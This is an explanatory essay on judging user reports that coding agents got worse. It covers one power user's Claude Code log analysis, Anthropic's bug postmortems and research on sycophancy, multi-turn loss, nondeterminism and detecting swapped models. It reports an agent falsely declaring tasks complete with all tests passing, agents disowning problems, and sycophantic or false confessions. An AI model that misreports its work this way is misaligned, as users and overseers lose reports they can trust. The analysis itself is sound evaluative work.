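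There is much less evidence from the good period than from the later ones. Vanik reports that 72 edits in the good period, or 6.2%, were to unread files, which implies about 1,160 edits in all. The same calculation for the degraded period (5,028 edits, or 33.7%) gives about 14,900. Edits from the same session also tend to resemble one another, so 1,160 edits provide less evidence than the same number of independent edits would. Vanik remembers January as normal, so its logs would have extended the baseline, but he says Claude deleted most of them.

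His work also changed. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of IREE. By March he was working on ten projects, with five to ten or more sessions running at once, and some of the agents were starting subagents to research or review code. He counts 1,498 requests to the model in February and 119,341 in March, which would be an 80-fold increase.

The February count must be incomplete. Vanik typed 5,608 prompts that month, and a prompt normally needs at least one request. In the good period alone, 1,160 edits made up 7.1% of tool calls, which implies about 16,000 calls. At March's rate of tool calls per request, those would have taken several thousand requests. The real increase was therefore much smaller than 80-fold, though by this account he was almost certainly running many more agents. The claim that the degraded model used 15 to 20 times more computing power per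 useful result depends on the same February count, so it is unreliable too.

As with failure rates, the mix of work affects the ratio. An agent might make 8 reads per edit in old, complicated code and 1.5 when building something new. If old code fell from 80% of its edits to 10%, its overall ratio would drop from 6.7 to about 2.2, even if it handled each kind of work as before. Vanik could check for this by calculating the ratio separately for each project he worked on throughout the period.

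Fewer reads may not mean less care, either. One user who replied to Cherny wondered whether the new million-token context window had played a part. An agent with a larger window can keep a file in context longer, so it has less need to reopen it. A subagent may also read a file and report to the main agent, which then makes the edit. The count of edits to unread files used only the "recent tool history", so it may have wrongly included some cases of both kinds.

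Vanik's satisfaction did not follow the ratio closely. The ratio had fallen to about 3 by the second half of February, but the analysis describes that month's workflow as "proven and productive", and the workflow's success encouraged him to run more agents in early March. He is less positive in his introductory note, where he writes that February "started sliding".

The stop hook recorded 173 catches after 8 March and none before, but it could only catch phrases while it was running, and Vanik does not say when he built it. According to the analysis, he added each phrase after a specific incident, and the hook was unnecessary in the good period. If he built it on 8 March, the day of its first catch, the earlier count had to be zero. The analysis also lists six occasions before 8 March when he had to correct the agent for disowning a problem, so that behaviour was not new. He published the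 list of phrases and could get a baseline by searching his saved February messages for them.

The hook also has false positives. It matches fragments such as "known issue", "existing bug" and "getting long" anywhere in the agent's last message, so an agent that correctly reported an old bug would set it off. The catches listed by type add up to 149, but those listed by day add up to 176.

Interruptions partly measure how closely the user is supervising. After 8 March, Vanik stopped running many agents at once and went back to watching one session at a time, which gave him more opportunity to interrupt each agent. The percentage changes in his language are also weaker evidence than they appear. His use of "simplest", a word he associated with lazy fixes, rose by 642%, but he used it 4 times before 8 March and 19 times after, in more than half a million words of prompts.

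Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the analysis and ended it with a plea to "give me back my ability to think". Some of the commentary does not match the tables. Claude marked a week with 1.7 reads per edit as the lowest, although a later week has 1.6, and named 5 p.m. as the worst hour for reasoning, although the estimates for 7 p.m. and 9 p.m. are lower. The counts could still be right, because a script can easily count tool calls, but an outsider would need the logs to check them.

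### When it changed

The weekly figures are more informative than the three periods, because readers can compare them with the dates of known changes to Claude Code.

| Week starting | Reads per edit | Changes that week |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | Log begins on 30 January |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Opus 4.6 and adaptive thinking (9 February) |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
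| 2 March | 2.5 | Lower default effort (4 March); reasoning text starts to disappear (5 March) |
| 9 March | 2.2 | No reasoning text left (12 March) |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Caching bug (26 March) |
| 30 March | 1.6 | Log ends on 1 April |

Excluding the incomplete first week, the largest drop came between the weeks of 9 and 16 February, more than two weeks before the first fault described in Anthropic's postmortem. About two-thirds of the decline between the week of 2 February and the end of the log had happened by the week of 23 February. The lower default and the caching bug may have worsened the decline later, but they cannot have started it. The instruction to write less came two weeks after the log ended.

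The analysis emphasises 8 March, when the share of thinking blocks without readable text passed 50% and a separate report of worse quality appeared. The summary says the loss of text "correlates precisely" with the decline. The weekly figures do not support this, because the ratio only fell from 2.5 to 2.2 around that date. If a measure has been falling for weeks, comparing everything before a date with everything after it will show a drop for almost any date.

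Vanik's larger workload cannot explain the February drop if he is right that he scaled up only in early March. Of the changes he and Cherny describe, only the launch of Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking came at about the same time as the drop.

### Why it changed

Vanik's own estimates suggest that hiding the text did not reduce the reasoning. If it had, the estimated length should have dropped in the second week of March, but it was about 560 characters before the text began to disappear and about 600 afterwards. These numbers are consistent with Cherny's statement that the change affected only the display.

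The evidence for rationing by server load is also poor. After 8 March, the estimated median length of reasoning was lower outside working hours (485 characters) than during them (589), the opposite of what users had suspected. The analysis also cites the large variation between hours as a sign of rationing. The longest hourly median signature was 8.8 times the shortest, compared with 2.6 times before. But the longest came from 1 a.m., which had only 13 blocks. Without that hour and 6 a.m., which had 50 blocks, the later ratio is also 2.6.

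A single user's logs contain no measure of server load. Anthropic told *Fortune* that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. But *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said it does not purposely degrade its models. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* reports that it also denied any link between the lower default and a shortage of computing power. The company has an obvious interest in saying so. Cherny described medium effort as a good balance of intelligence, speed and cost, so cost played some part in the decision, though that is a weaker claim than secret, hour-by-hour rationing.

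The remaining theory is that the model reasoned less and so made worse edits. Reads per edit and estimated reasoning length both fell in February, and Cherny's finding about the five sessions also supports it. But all the blocks with both a signature and readable text came from before 12 March, so the length estimate assumes that the relationship between the two stayed the same afterwards. Cherny also said that the readable text was itself a summary.

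The baseline of 2,200 characters probably comes from few blocks. Elsewhere, the analysis gives a median of roughly 550 to 600 characters for the whole period from 30 January to 7 March, so most of the blocks must date from the later weeks, when reasoning was shorter. A lower median per block also does not necessarily mean less reasoning per task. A model that thinks four times, for 700 characters each time, has reasoned more than one that thinks once for 2,200. Vanik would need to add up the reasoning for each task to tell whether it fell.

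The most serious problem is that the model may have changed. The baseline for reasoning ends on 8 February, and Cherny says Opus 4.6 launched the next day. If Vanik was using Opus 4.5 until then, he was comparing two models, and the new one could both reason in shorter blocks and read fewer files without one causing the other. Claude Code's logs record the model's name, so he could separate the figures by model, but the analysis does not.

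One participant in the discussion with Cherny asked Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to plan the same refactoring on the same machine, both with high reasoning. Opus 4.6 took twice as long and produced an unusable plan. It was a single trial, and Opus 4.6 seemed to have kept notes from an earlier failed attempt, which could have affected the result.

Subagents are another possible confound. InfoQ (2026) reports a complaint from Reddit that Claude Code was passing tasks to subagents running on Haiku, a cheaper Anthropic model, and that the postmortem had not addressed this. Subagents made 26% of Vanik's requests in March. If many of those requests went to Haiku, some of the behaviour he attributed to Opus could have come from Haiku.

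The lower default effort may not have affected Vanik, because it applied only to people who had not chosen a level. Another user told Cherny that Vanik already had every suggested setting at its maximum, and Vanik also said he had turned adaptive thinking off. It is unclear when he chose these settings. If he did so in March, after noticing a problem, adaptive thinking could still explain the February drop. If he had them from the start, neither change Cherny named can explain the decline.

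A longer log could have been a much better test. Anthropic raised the default effort on 7 April, fixed the caching bug on 10 April and removed the instruction to write less on 20 April. If Vanik had kept doing similar work with the default settings, and his reads per edit had recovered just after one of those dates, that would have been fairly strong evidence for the corresponding cause, since a gradual change in workload would be unlikely to reverse in the same few days. But the log ended while the lower default and the caching bug were both still in place.

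### Who was affected

Anthropic has not said how many people the three faults affected. The lower default applied to everyone who had not chosen an effort level, and most users stayed on medium even after the company made the setting easier to see. The faults did not affect developers who used Anthropic's API, which lets other software call the model directly.

Whether users encountered the caching bug depended on their habits. Someone who finished every session in one sitting would never have encountered it. When Willison wrote about the postmortem, he had 11 sessions open, many of them left for an hour or even days, and he estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. Such a user could have had a very bad two weeks while a colleague with the same model and settings noticed nothing.

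Some complaints don't match any of the three faults. One user who replied to Cherny had always kept effort on high, and used messages sent to colleagues at the time to date the decline to between 20 and 23 March, before the caching bug. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft whom Nolan quotes, found Claude Code "extremely sloppy" even with effort set to maximum. Another user in Cherny's thread, who used high effort for almost everything, thought Opus 4.6 was a huge improvement.

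Axios suggests that people may have got used to a tool that once impressed them and started to notice its flaws. This could explain some of the complaints, and perhaps some of Vanik's swearing, but it would not directly change how many files an agent opens.

Outside measurements were no clearer. The head of the security firm TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality by tracking defects, security issues and task completion rates, but Nolan does not explain how the team combined these into one figure. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode as evidence of worse code. In those tests, Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1 and around 30% for OpenAI's models. These figures show Claude doing worse than OpenAI's models, but almost no change between the two versions of Opus. A public tracker that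 benchmarks Claude Code was rating its performance as normal when Vanik's analysis began to circulate.

Anthropic began investigating in early March but had trouble telling the complaints apart from the usual variation in feedback. According to the company, neither its staff's everyday use of Claude Code nor its tests reproduced the problems at first. Each fault affected a different group of users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. When asked how the team checks for such regressions, Cherny said it uses "a mix of evals and vibes."

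The caching bug was particularly hard to find. It got past human and automated code review and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments also obscured it, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Once they began investigating, they took more than a week to confirm the cause.

Anthropic said that users had made the fixes possible by using the feedback command or posting "specific, reproducible examples online". It did not mention Vanik's analysis. A feedback report includes the conversation, which engineers can examine for a fault in a particular session, whereas his averages could only show that something had changed. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the same version of Claude Code as the public.

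## How a user's habits change what the model does

Willison's habit of returning to old sessions exposed him to the caching bug. Habits also matter when the software has no bugs, because a language model generates its reply from all the text in its context window. Besides the latest message, that text can include the system prompt, a file of the user's standing rules, notes saved from earlier conversations, and the earlier messages in the session. Apart from the system prompt, most of it comes from the user or responds to the user.

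The rate at which a behaviour appears in one person's log therefore combines two things:

rate in the log = sum, over all kinds of context, of (share of the user's sessions with that context × probability of the behaviour in that context)

The probabilities depend on the model and its settings and are the same for everyone, while the shares depend on the user. Two people who give the same model the same task can get different failure rates because one writes a curt line and the other adds a long checklist, as Greenblatt did. Behaviour caused by the user's prompts, rules or reactions is called user-induced.

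### Wording and tone

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya et al., 2026) tested how the force of an objection changes a model's reply. Each of 14 models answered 210 questions on subjects such as health, law and history. The researchers then objected to the same answer in mild, medium or strong terms, ranging from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". The models apologised in 22.5% of replies to mild objections and 42.4% of replies to strong ones. Since the answers were the same, the extra apologies came from the user's tone.

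Tone also seems to affect whether a model corrects the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, sent 14 models 3,298 messages containing doubtful claims and counted how often the models failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. On average, they failed 34.2% of the time when the user signalled that they did not want to hear disagreement, and 14.0% when the user signalled openness to it. Some of that gap may have other causes, because the two groups of messages contained different claims and the LLM judge took the user's openness into account. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that emotional context also increases sycophancy.

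Models also copy the way people write, which linguists call convergence. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) tested this in *Do language models accommodate their users?* by having 16 open models replace one speaker's lines, from the sixth turn on, in conversations from radio interviews, film scripts and a set of everyday dialogues. They scored how closely each line matched the length of the previous one as 1 − |a − b|/(a + b), where a and b are the two lengths. A reply of equal length scores 1, and a 30-word reply to a 10-word message scores 0.5. The models matched the other speaker's length significantly more closely than the original human had in 62.5% of comparisons, and reused more of the other speaker's words in 79.2%.

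Larger models and those trained to follow instructions generally converged less, so the effect may be weaker in current commercial systems. If it also occurs in coding agents, which the study did not test, users who write tersely may get terse progress reports with less room to describe problems.

### Long sessions

Many users explain what they want bit by bit. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) measured how this affects performance by splitting complete instructions, such as a word problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs, into pieces. The model received either the whole instruction at once or at most one piece per turn from a simulated user. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average when the instruction came in pieces. The models tended to guess the missing details, propose a solution too early and then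 rely on it.

The models' best attempts at each task got only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew a lot. Long sessions therefore add both failures and noise to a user's log. A user could repeat a conversation almost word for word and get a good result once and a bad one the next time.

Some of the loss from spreading a question over several turns can come from rewording alone. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) used 750 questions to test systems that look up documents before they answer. It compared the original question, the same information as a list of clues in one message, and the clues spread over several turns. For some systems, much of the loss already appeared when the clues came in one message.

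Newer models still have the problem. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on more recent models and found that the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reported drops of 0.137 to 0.224 on a 0-to-1 scale for five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5.

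Other studies found losses in more realistic conversations. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six older models wrote code while the requirements changed over eight turns, and 40 to 73% of tasks lost some behaviour that had worked earlier. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third. Patients' follow-up questions may be harder, so this result is weaker evidence about conversation length than a test that holds the task constant.

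Li and colleagues also tested how much of the loss came from the model's own earlier replies. They replayed the user's side of 2,973 conversations word for word but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". The average score rose by 0.027, only about an eighth to a fifth of the loss. In a second test, they took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of them. Some of these improvements were probably luck, because they tried about six positions in each conversation. However, in a control test on one model, replacing replies helped more than simply rerunning the conversation.

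In some sessions, a failure at the end depends on a reply the user accepted several turns earlier. Laban's team recommends that, when things go wrong, users start a new chat with a summary of all their requests so far. A user who does this may log fewer failures than one who keeps arguing in the same session, even if both use the same model for the same work.

### Saved memory

Many chatbots save facts about a user and add them to later conversations. This can increase sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter a user when it should not. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 students used a chatbot for two weeks and made 90 queries each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas based on Reddit posts whose readers had decided the poster was in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic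 if it never suggested that the user had done something wrong.

Without any saved context, Gemini 2.5 Pro was sycophantic 30% of the time. Adding a memory profile, a summary of one student's conversations, was associated with a 45-percentage-point increase. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Giving the models the full conversations instead had much smaller effects on Gemini (12 points), GPT 4.1 Mini (4) and Claude (2). But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues think this may have influenced the models more than the facts about the student did.

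Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each message with a particular fictional person in mind, and gave the model that person's profile, someone else's or none. The matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average, while someone else's had little effect. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. It was also smaller when a long conversation came between the profile and the message.

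These experiments used advice questions and invented people, so the size of the effect on a power user's technical work is unknown. A user who complains of flattery in a field report should still say whether memory was on, because the model gets different input from a reader who has it off.

### Rules files

A coding agent usually reads a file of standing rules at the start of each session. When the agent ignores a rule, users often blame the file's length or layout. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested this in 1,650 sessions of Claude Code with a trivial rule that every new or modified function should begin with the comment "// @tracked". No model added the comment without the file, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 added it to 67.7% of functions when it had the file in the standard set-up. McMillan lengthened the file from 25 lines to 500, moved the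 rule, split the material over several files and added a contradictory rule elsewhere. None of these changes made a detectable difference.

The task mattered much more. Compliance was 84.4% when the agent built a new button and 45.1% when it refactored a sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall as the agent wrote more functions in a session, though McMillan noticed this only during the analysis and the pattern varied between tasks. So a user's mix of tasks affects how often they see the rule broken, as it does with failure rates.

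The rules file also seemed to make Claude Opus 4.7 less likely to ask a clarifying question instead of writing code, although the rule did not mention such questions. The model asked a question in 20 of 50 trials without a rules file and in 18 of 100 with one.

A rules file can produce what looks like a false report of success. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a 278-word file and scored their work with hidden tests. One rule told the agents to add idempotency keys, which are labels that stop a repeated request from taking effect twice. Another told them to do exactly what the task asked, which did not include adding keys. Three agents left the keys out, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 points. OpenAI's Codex CLI added them, and its score fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it, while a neutral file of the same length did no harm.

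In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed. The tests it had written itself did pass, but its code failed more than half of the hidden tests. In a power user's log, these steps could easily look like dishonesty, even though the problem began with a conflict between two of the user's rules. Dhuri ran each combination only once, and the 11 steps came from four small projects, so the result shows that this can happen but gives a poor estimate of how often.

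### How early habits persist

People settle into a few ways of asking for things, though using more could reduce the effect of any one style. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) examined 139,535 chat sessions from 7,955 users in 2023 and 2024. They separated what each opening message asked for from the words around the request, such as "please" or "can you help me". Among regular users, the number of different requests grew steadily, but the number of ways of asking levelled off at two to four within about five sessions. According to the curves they fitted, the average regular user had made about 14 kinds of request after 20 sessions, in only three or four styles.

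Users' early sessions predicted their later ones. People who used "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of their later sessions, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Across the 13 words and phrases tested, later use was 5.7 to 49.4 times as common among people who had used the word or phrase early. This is called path-dependence, because where users end up depends on where they happened to start. Some people are more polite than others, but the effect was still large in a statistical model that allowed for such differences. The researchers say their data cannot establish causes. They also found no sign that users became more like one another with experience.

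One person's log can therefore contain thousands of sessions and very few styles. If habits affect the failure rate, the expected squared error from using one user's rate as an estimate for all users is roughly:

variance between users + (variance between one user's sessions ÷ number of sessions)

A longer log reduces the random error in estimating one user's failure rate, but not the difference between that user's rate and the average across users. Suppose, using invented figures, that failure rates average 20% and vary between users with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An estimate from 100 sessions with one randomly chosen user would typically miss the average by 10.7 points, and an estimate from 10,000 sessions would still miss it by 10.0. Sampling twenty users with 100 sessions each would reduce the error to 2.4 points, with a fifth as many sessions as the longer log. Power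 users are not a random sample, so their logs could be further off.

Changes in a user's habits can also distort comparisons between models. In the chat study, 246 people switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and their phrasing changed much more at the switch than it had over their last few sessions with GPT-3.5. When a power user compares sessions from before and after an upgrade, some of the differences may therefore come from the user's phrasing rather than the model. The data cover only opening messages to chatbots, but rewriting a rules file when a new coding model comes out could have the same effect.

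### Confessions under accusation

Field reports often quote a model admitting fault after a user writes something like "that was lazy". But the accusation is part of the text that produced the reply, and models often agree with users. In the study by Alnasser and colleagues, replies to objections sided with or soothed the user 85% of the time, yet kept the original claim 65% of the time. About a third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those still kept the disputed claim. An apology is therefore poor evidence that the model has found anything wrong with its answer.

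Models also sometimes make false confessions. In tests of lie detectors, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) asked models about hidden traits that nobody had trained into them. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on 17.5 to 20% of questions, and two Qwen models did so on 0 to 2.5%.

The value of a confession as evidence depends on how often an innocent model would make the same one. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that the model deliberately cut a corner, and that a guilty model always confesses. A confession raises the chance of guilt to 36% if an innocent model confesses 20% of the time, and to 82% if it confesses 2.5% of the time. Users rarely know their own model's rate of false confession, and a harsh accusation may well increase it.

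Some admissions are useful because the user can check them. If a model says it skipped the tests, the log will show whether it ran them. The log cannot confirm an admission of laziness, which is a claim about motive. A user could test such an admission by copying the session several times and accusing the model of a different motive in each copy, such as laziness, excessive caution or worry about running out of time. If the model accepts every accusation, its answers are weak evidence of why it skipped the tests.

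### Separating the user's part from the model's

A failure that appears with one ordinary style of prompting is still a fact about the model, although a company could answer almost any complaint by pointing to the user's prompts. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that poor results in long conversations reflect a breakdown between user and model rather than a lack of capability. But people commonly explain what they want in stages, and a product for the public has to cope with that. When a model encourages a user's delusions, that is also a fact about the model, and more is at stake.

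There is also experimental evidence that the model matters. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small open models to respond to an instruction given in pieces as they would to the whole instruction. When instructions arrived in pieces, the trained models reached 92 to 100% of their performance on whole instructions. This fits Liu and colleagues' view that the models already had the capability, but it means developers can remove most of the failure without asking users to change their habits.

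"The user caused it" and "it appears only under these conditions" are different claims. The first means that something particular to this user's input brought the failure about, and that other ordinary ways of asking for the same thing would have avoided it. The second means that anyone who creates the same conditions is likely to see the failure, however common or rare those conditions are. Researchers can tell them apart by changing one part of the situation at a time:

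| What changes | What stays the same | What it means if the failure stops |
|---|---|---|
| The rules file, replaced by a neutral one of equal length | Task, prompts and model | Something in the user's rules contributed |
| The prompts, rewritten by someone who has not seen the originals | Task, rules and model | The user's wording contributed |
| The user, with several other people each doing the whole task | Task, rules and model | The user's wording, reactions or supervision contributed |
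| The model | Task, prompts and rules | The original model copes worse with this input |

Each version needs several runs to allow for chance. If the failure persists when other people write the prompts and the rules, the original user's habits probably don't explain it.

Sometimes any one of several changes will stop a failure. In Dhuri's tests, Codex did well without the rules file and the other agents did well with it, so the failure required both Codex and the file. Blaming either one alone would be misleading. It is more useful to report that Codex, given this file and tasks of this kind, can add a requirement nobody asked for and then declare the work complete.

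Recorded prompts are an imperfect substitute for a person because they don't change in response to the model. If the model gives a better answer on the third turn of a replay, the user's next recorded message will still be a complaint about the old one. Li and colleagues accept this limit and measure only the effect of changing the model's replies while the user's messages stay fixed. To find out whether a user's reactions make a failure worse, researchers need other people to do the same task from the beginning and respond to what the model does.

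## Telling the model apart from the software and servers around it

A failure not caused by the user's habits can still have many causes. A coding agent's reply depends on the model's weights (the numbers produced by training), the harness, the provider's instructions and the servers that run the model. A fault in any of the last three can look to the user like a worse model.

### Eight possible causes of one symptom

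Suppose a user tells a coding agent never to edit a certain folder, and an hour later the agent edits it. The fault could be in any layer of the system, and in most layers it would leave little trace in the user's log.

| Layer | How it could lead to the edit | Trace in the user's log |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | A new version of the model is worse at following old instructions | The model's name, but nothing if the provider changes the model and keeps the name |
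| System prompt | The provider adds an instruction that conflicts with the rule | The text, if the harness saves it; nothing if the provider adds it on its servers |
| Harness version | An update changes how the harness passes on the user's rules | A version number, if the harness saves one |
| Reasoning effort | The model acts without going back over its instructions | The setting, if the harness saves it, but usually not the reasoning |
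| Context trimming | The software drops or shortens the message with the rule | Sometimes a summary or marker; the log may keep the full message even if the model no longer receives it |
| Routing | The request goes to a weaker model or a misconfigured server | Usually none |
| Hardware and numerical faults | A calculation error makes the software pick the wrong word | Sometimes odd characters or broken code, otherwise none |
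| Chance | The software picks words partly at random, and this run went badly | None in a single session, but repeated runs give different results |

Most of these have happened. The faults Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 involved reasoning effort, context trimming and the system prompt. Routing failed in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 with an automatic switch that chose which model answered each query. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that the switch broke for "a chunk of the day" and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman also promised to make it clearer which model was answering, which suggests users had found it hard to tell.

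An apparent decline can have several causes. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's Codex team investigated complaints that its coding agent had got worse and found no large problem that would explain a steady decline. The team blamed several smaller faults and gradual shifts in behaviour. New features, including compaction, which shortens a long conversation to fit the context window, had encouraged some of these shifts.

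### Anthropic's three server bugs of 2025

In early August 2025, some Claude users began to complain of worse replies. On 17 September, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributed the complaints entirely to three bugs in the systems that run its models.

The routing bug began on 5 August. It sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a longer context window, and those servers gave worse replies. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

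The corruption bug came from a faulty configuration on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for just over a week.

The third bug affected how the software picked each token. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable candidates, and for some batch sizes and configurations this method returned completely wrong results. An older workaround had been hiding the fault until Anthropic removed it in late August, thinking the underlying problem was fixed. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, but could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4.

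Users gave contradictory reports because the bugs had different symptoms and affected different models and platforms. The routing was also "sticky". Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too, which concentrated the bad replies on fewer users. If the system had instead misrouted each request independently at the initial 0.8% rate, a user who sent 100 requests would have had a 55% chance of at least one bad reply, but would rarely have had more than three.

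In a power user's log, this bug would appear as a few bad sessions among many good ones. But a whole session can also go bad because the model builds on an early mistake, so the pattern doesn't identify the cause. Only the corruption bug left evidence that a user could easily recognise.

Comparing platforms might have helped, since Amazon and Google also offer Claude through their own cloud services. The routing bug affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's, and the corruption bug affected neither. A developer who ran the same task many times on Google's service and on Anthropic's in late August could have found that the same model did worse on Anthropic's.

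Anthropic took weeks to find the bugs, even with full access to its own servers. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change, which had seemed routine. The token-selection bug was especially hard to track down because its behaviour depended on which operations had run before it and even on whether debugging tools were on.

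Anthropic also wrote that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, a claim outsiders cannot check. Users who blamed the servers were still right about where the problem was, whatever they believed about Anthropic's motive.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is

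P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the token's score and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. As T approaches zero, the highest-scoring token gets a probability close to 1. At temperature zero, the same prompt should therefore produce the same reply every time.

In practice, a model set to temperature zero often gives different replies to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which researchers gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies had the same first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

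Rounding can make the same model give different replies to the same prompt. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order of additions inside the model. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply builds on that choice.

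Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of operations, and all 1,000 replies came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fastest version of this method took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26, so providers have a reason not to use it.

A changed answer is therefore weak evidence of a changed model, even at temperature zero. Server load can change a reply, so a model may behave differently at busy times, but nothing in the experiment suggests that load makes replies worse on average. One different token early in a coding agent's session could lead it to open a different file, and two runs of the same task could then end very differently.

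### Detecting a swapped or compressed model

Some users suspect that providers secretly substitute a cheaper model. One way to cut costs is quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of detecting such changes from outside and found most of them easy to defeat.

Classifiers trained to tell a model's writing from that of its quantised (compressed) version were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same type of classifier was about 98% accurate at telling entirely different models apart. Benchmarks were little help either. One large Llama model scored 78.17% on a standard knowledge test, and its quantised version scored 77.84%. A statistical comparison of the two models' outputs could detect some quantised models, but it did no better than chance when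 only 20% of the replies came from the quantised model.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports similar trouble, as none of the three methods it compared could reliably detect 8-bit versions of two of the models. Its new test was better than the other methods at detecting a hidden system prompt, so some layers are easier to check than others.

Detection works much better when the provider returns log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave the leading candidates for each token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (addresses where software can reach a particular model at a particular provider). Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints. None were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints, and 34 involved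 models with public weights.

The method is extremely sensitive, but it cannot tell a new model from new hardware or software. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes; two did not reply and two said they could not share details. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the text of the reply. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely. If two tokens have equal scores and a small change to the model raises one score by 0.01, that token's probability rises from 50% to only 50.25% at a temperature of 1, but to 99.995% at a temperature of 0.001. At the lower temperature, a few repeated queries are therefore enough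 to notice the change.

They monitored 53 endpoints in this way for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One provider's public change log confirmed that, in one of these cases, the provider had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers could not see the first token of output. This seriously limits its use for monitoring current reasoning models.

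The clearest evidence of model substitution concerns unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints from three services that resell access to well-known models. It used a fingerprinting test, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. Eleven endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. When the researchers tried the test on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of those serving the advertised model. At that rate, 24 such endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so testing error is unlikely to explain the eleven mismatches.

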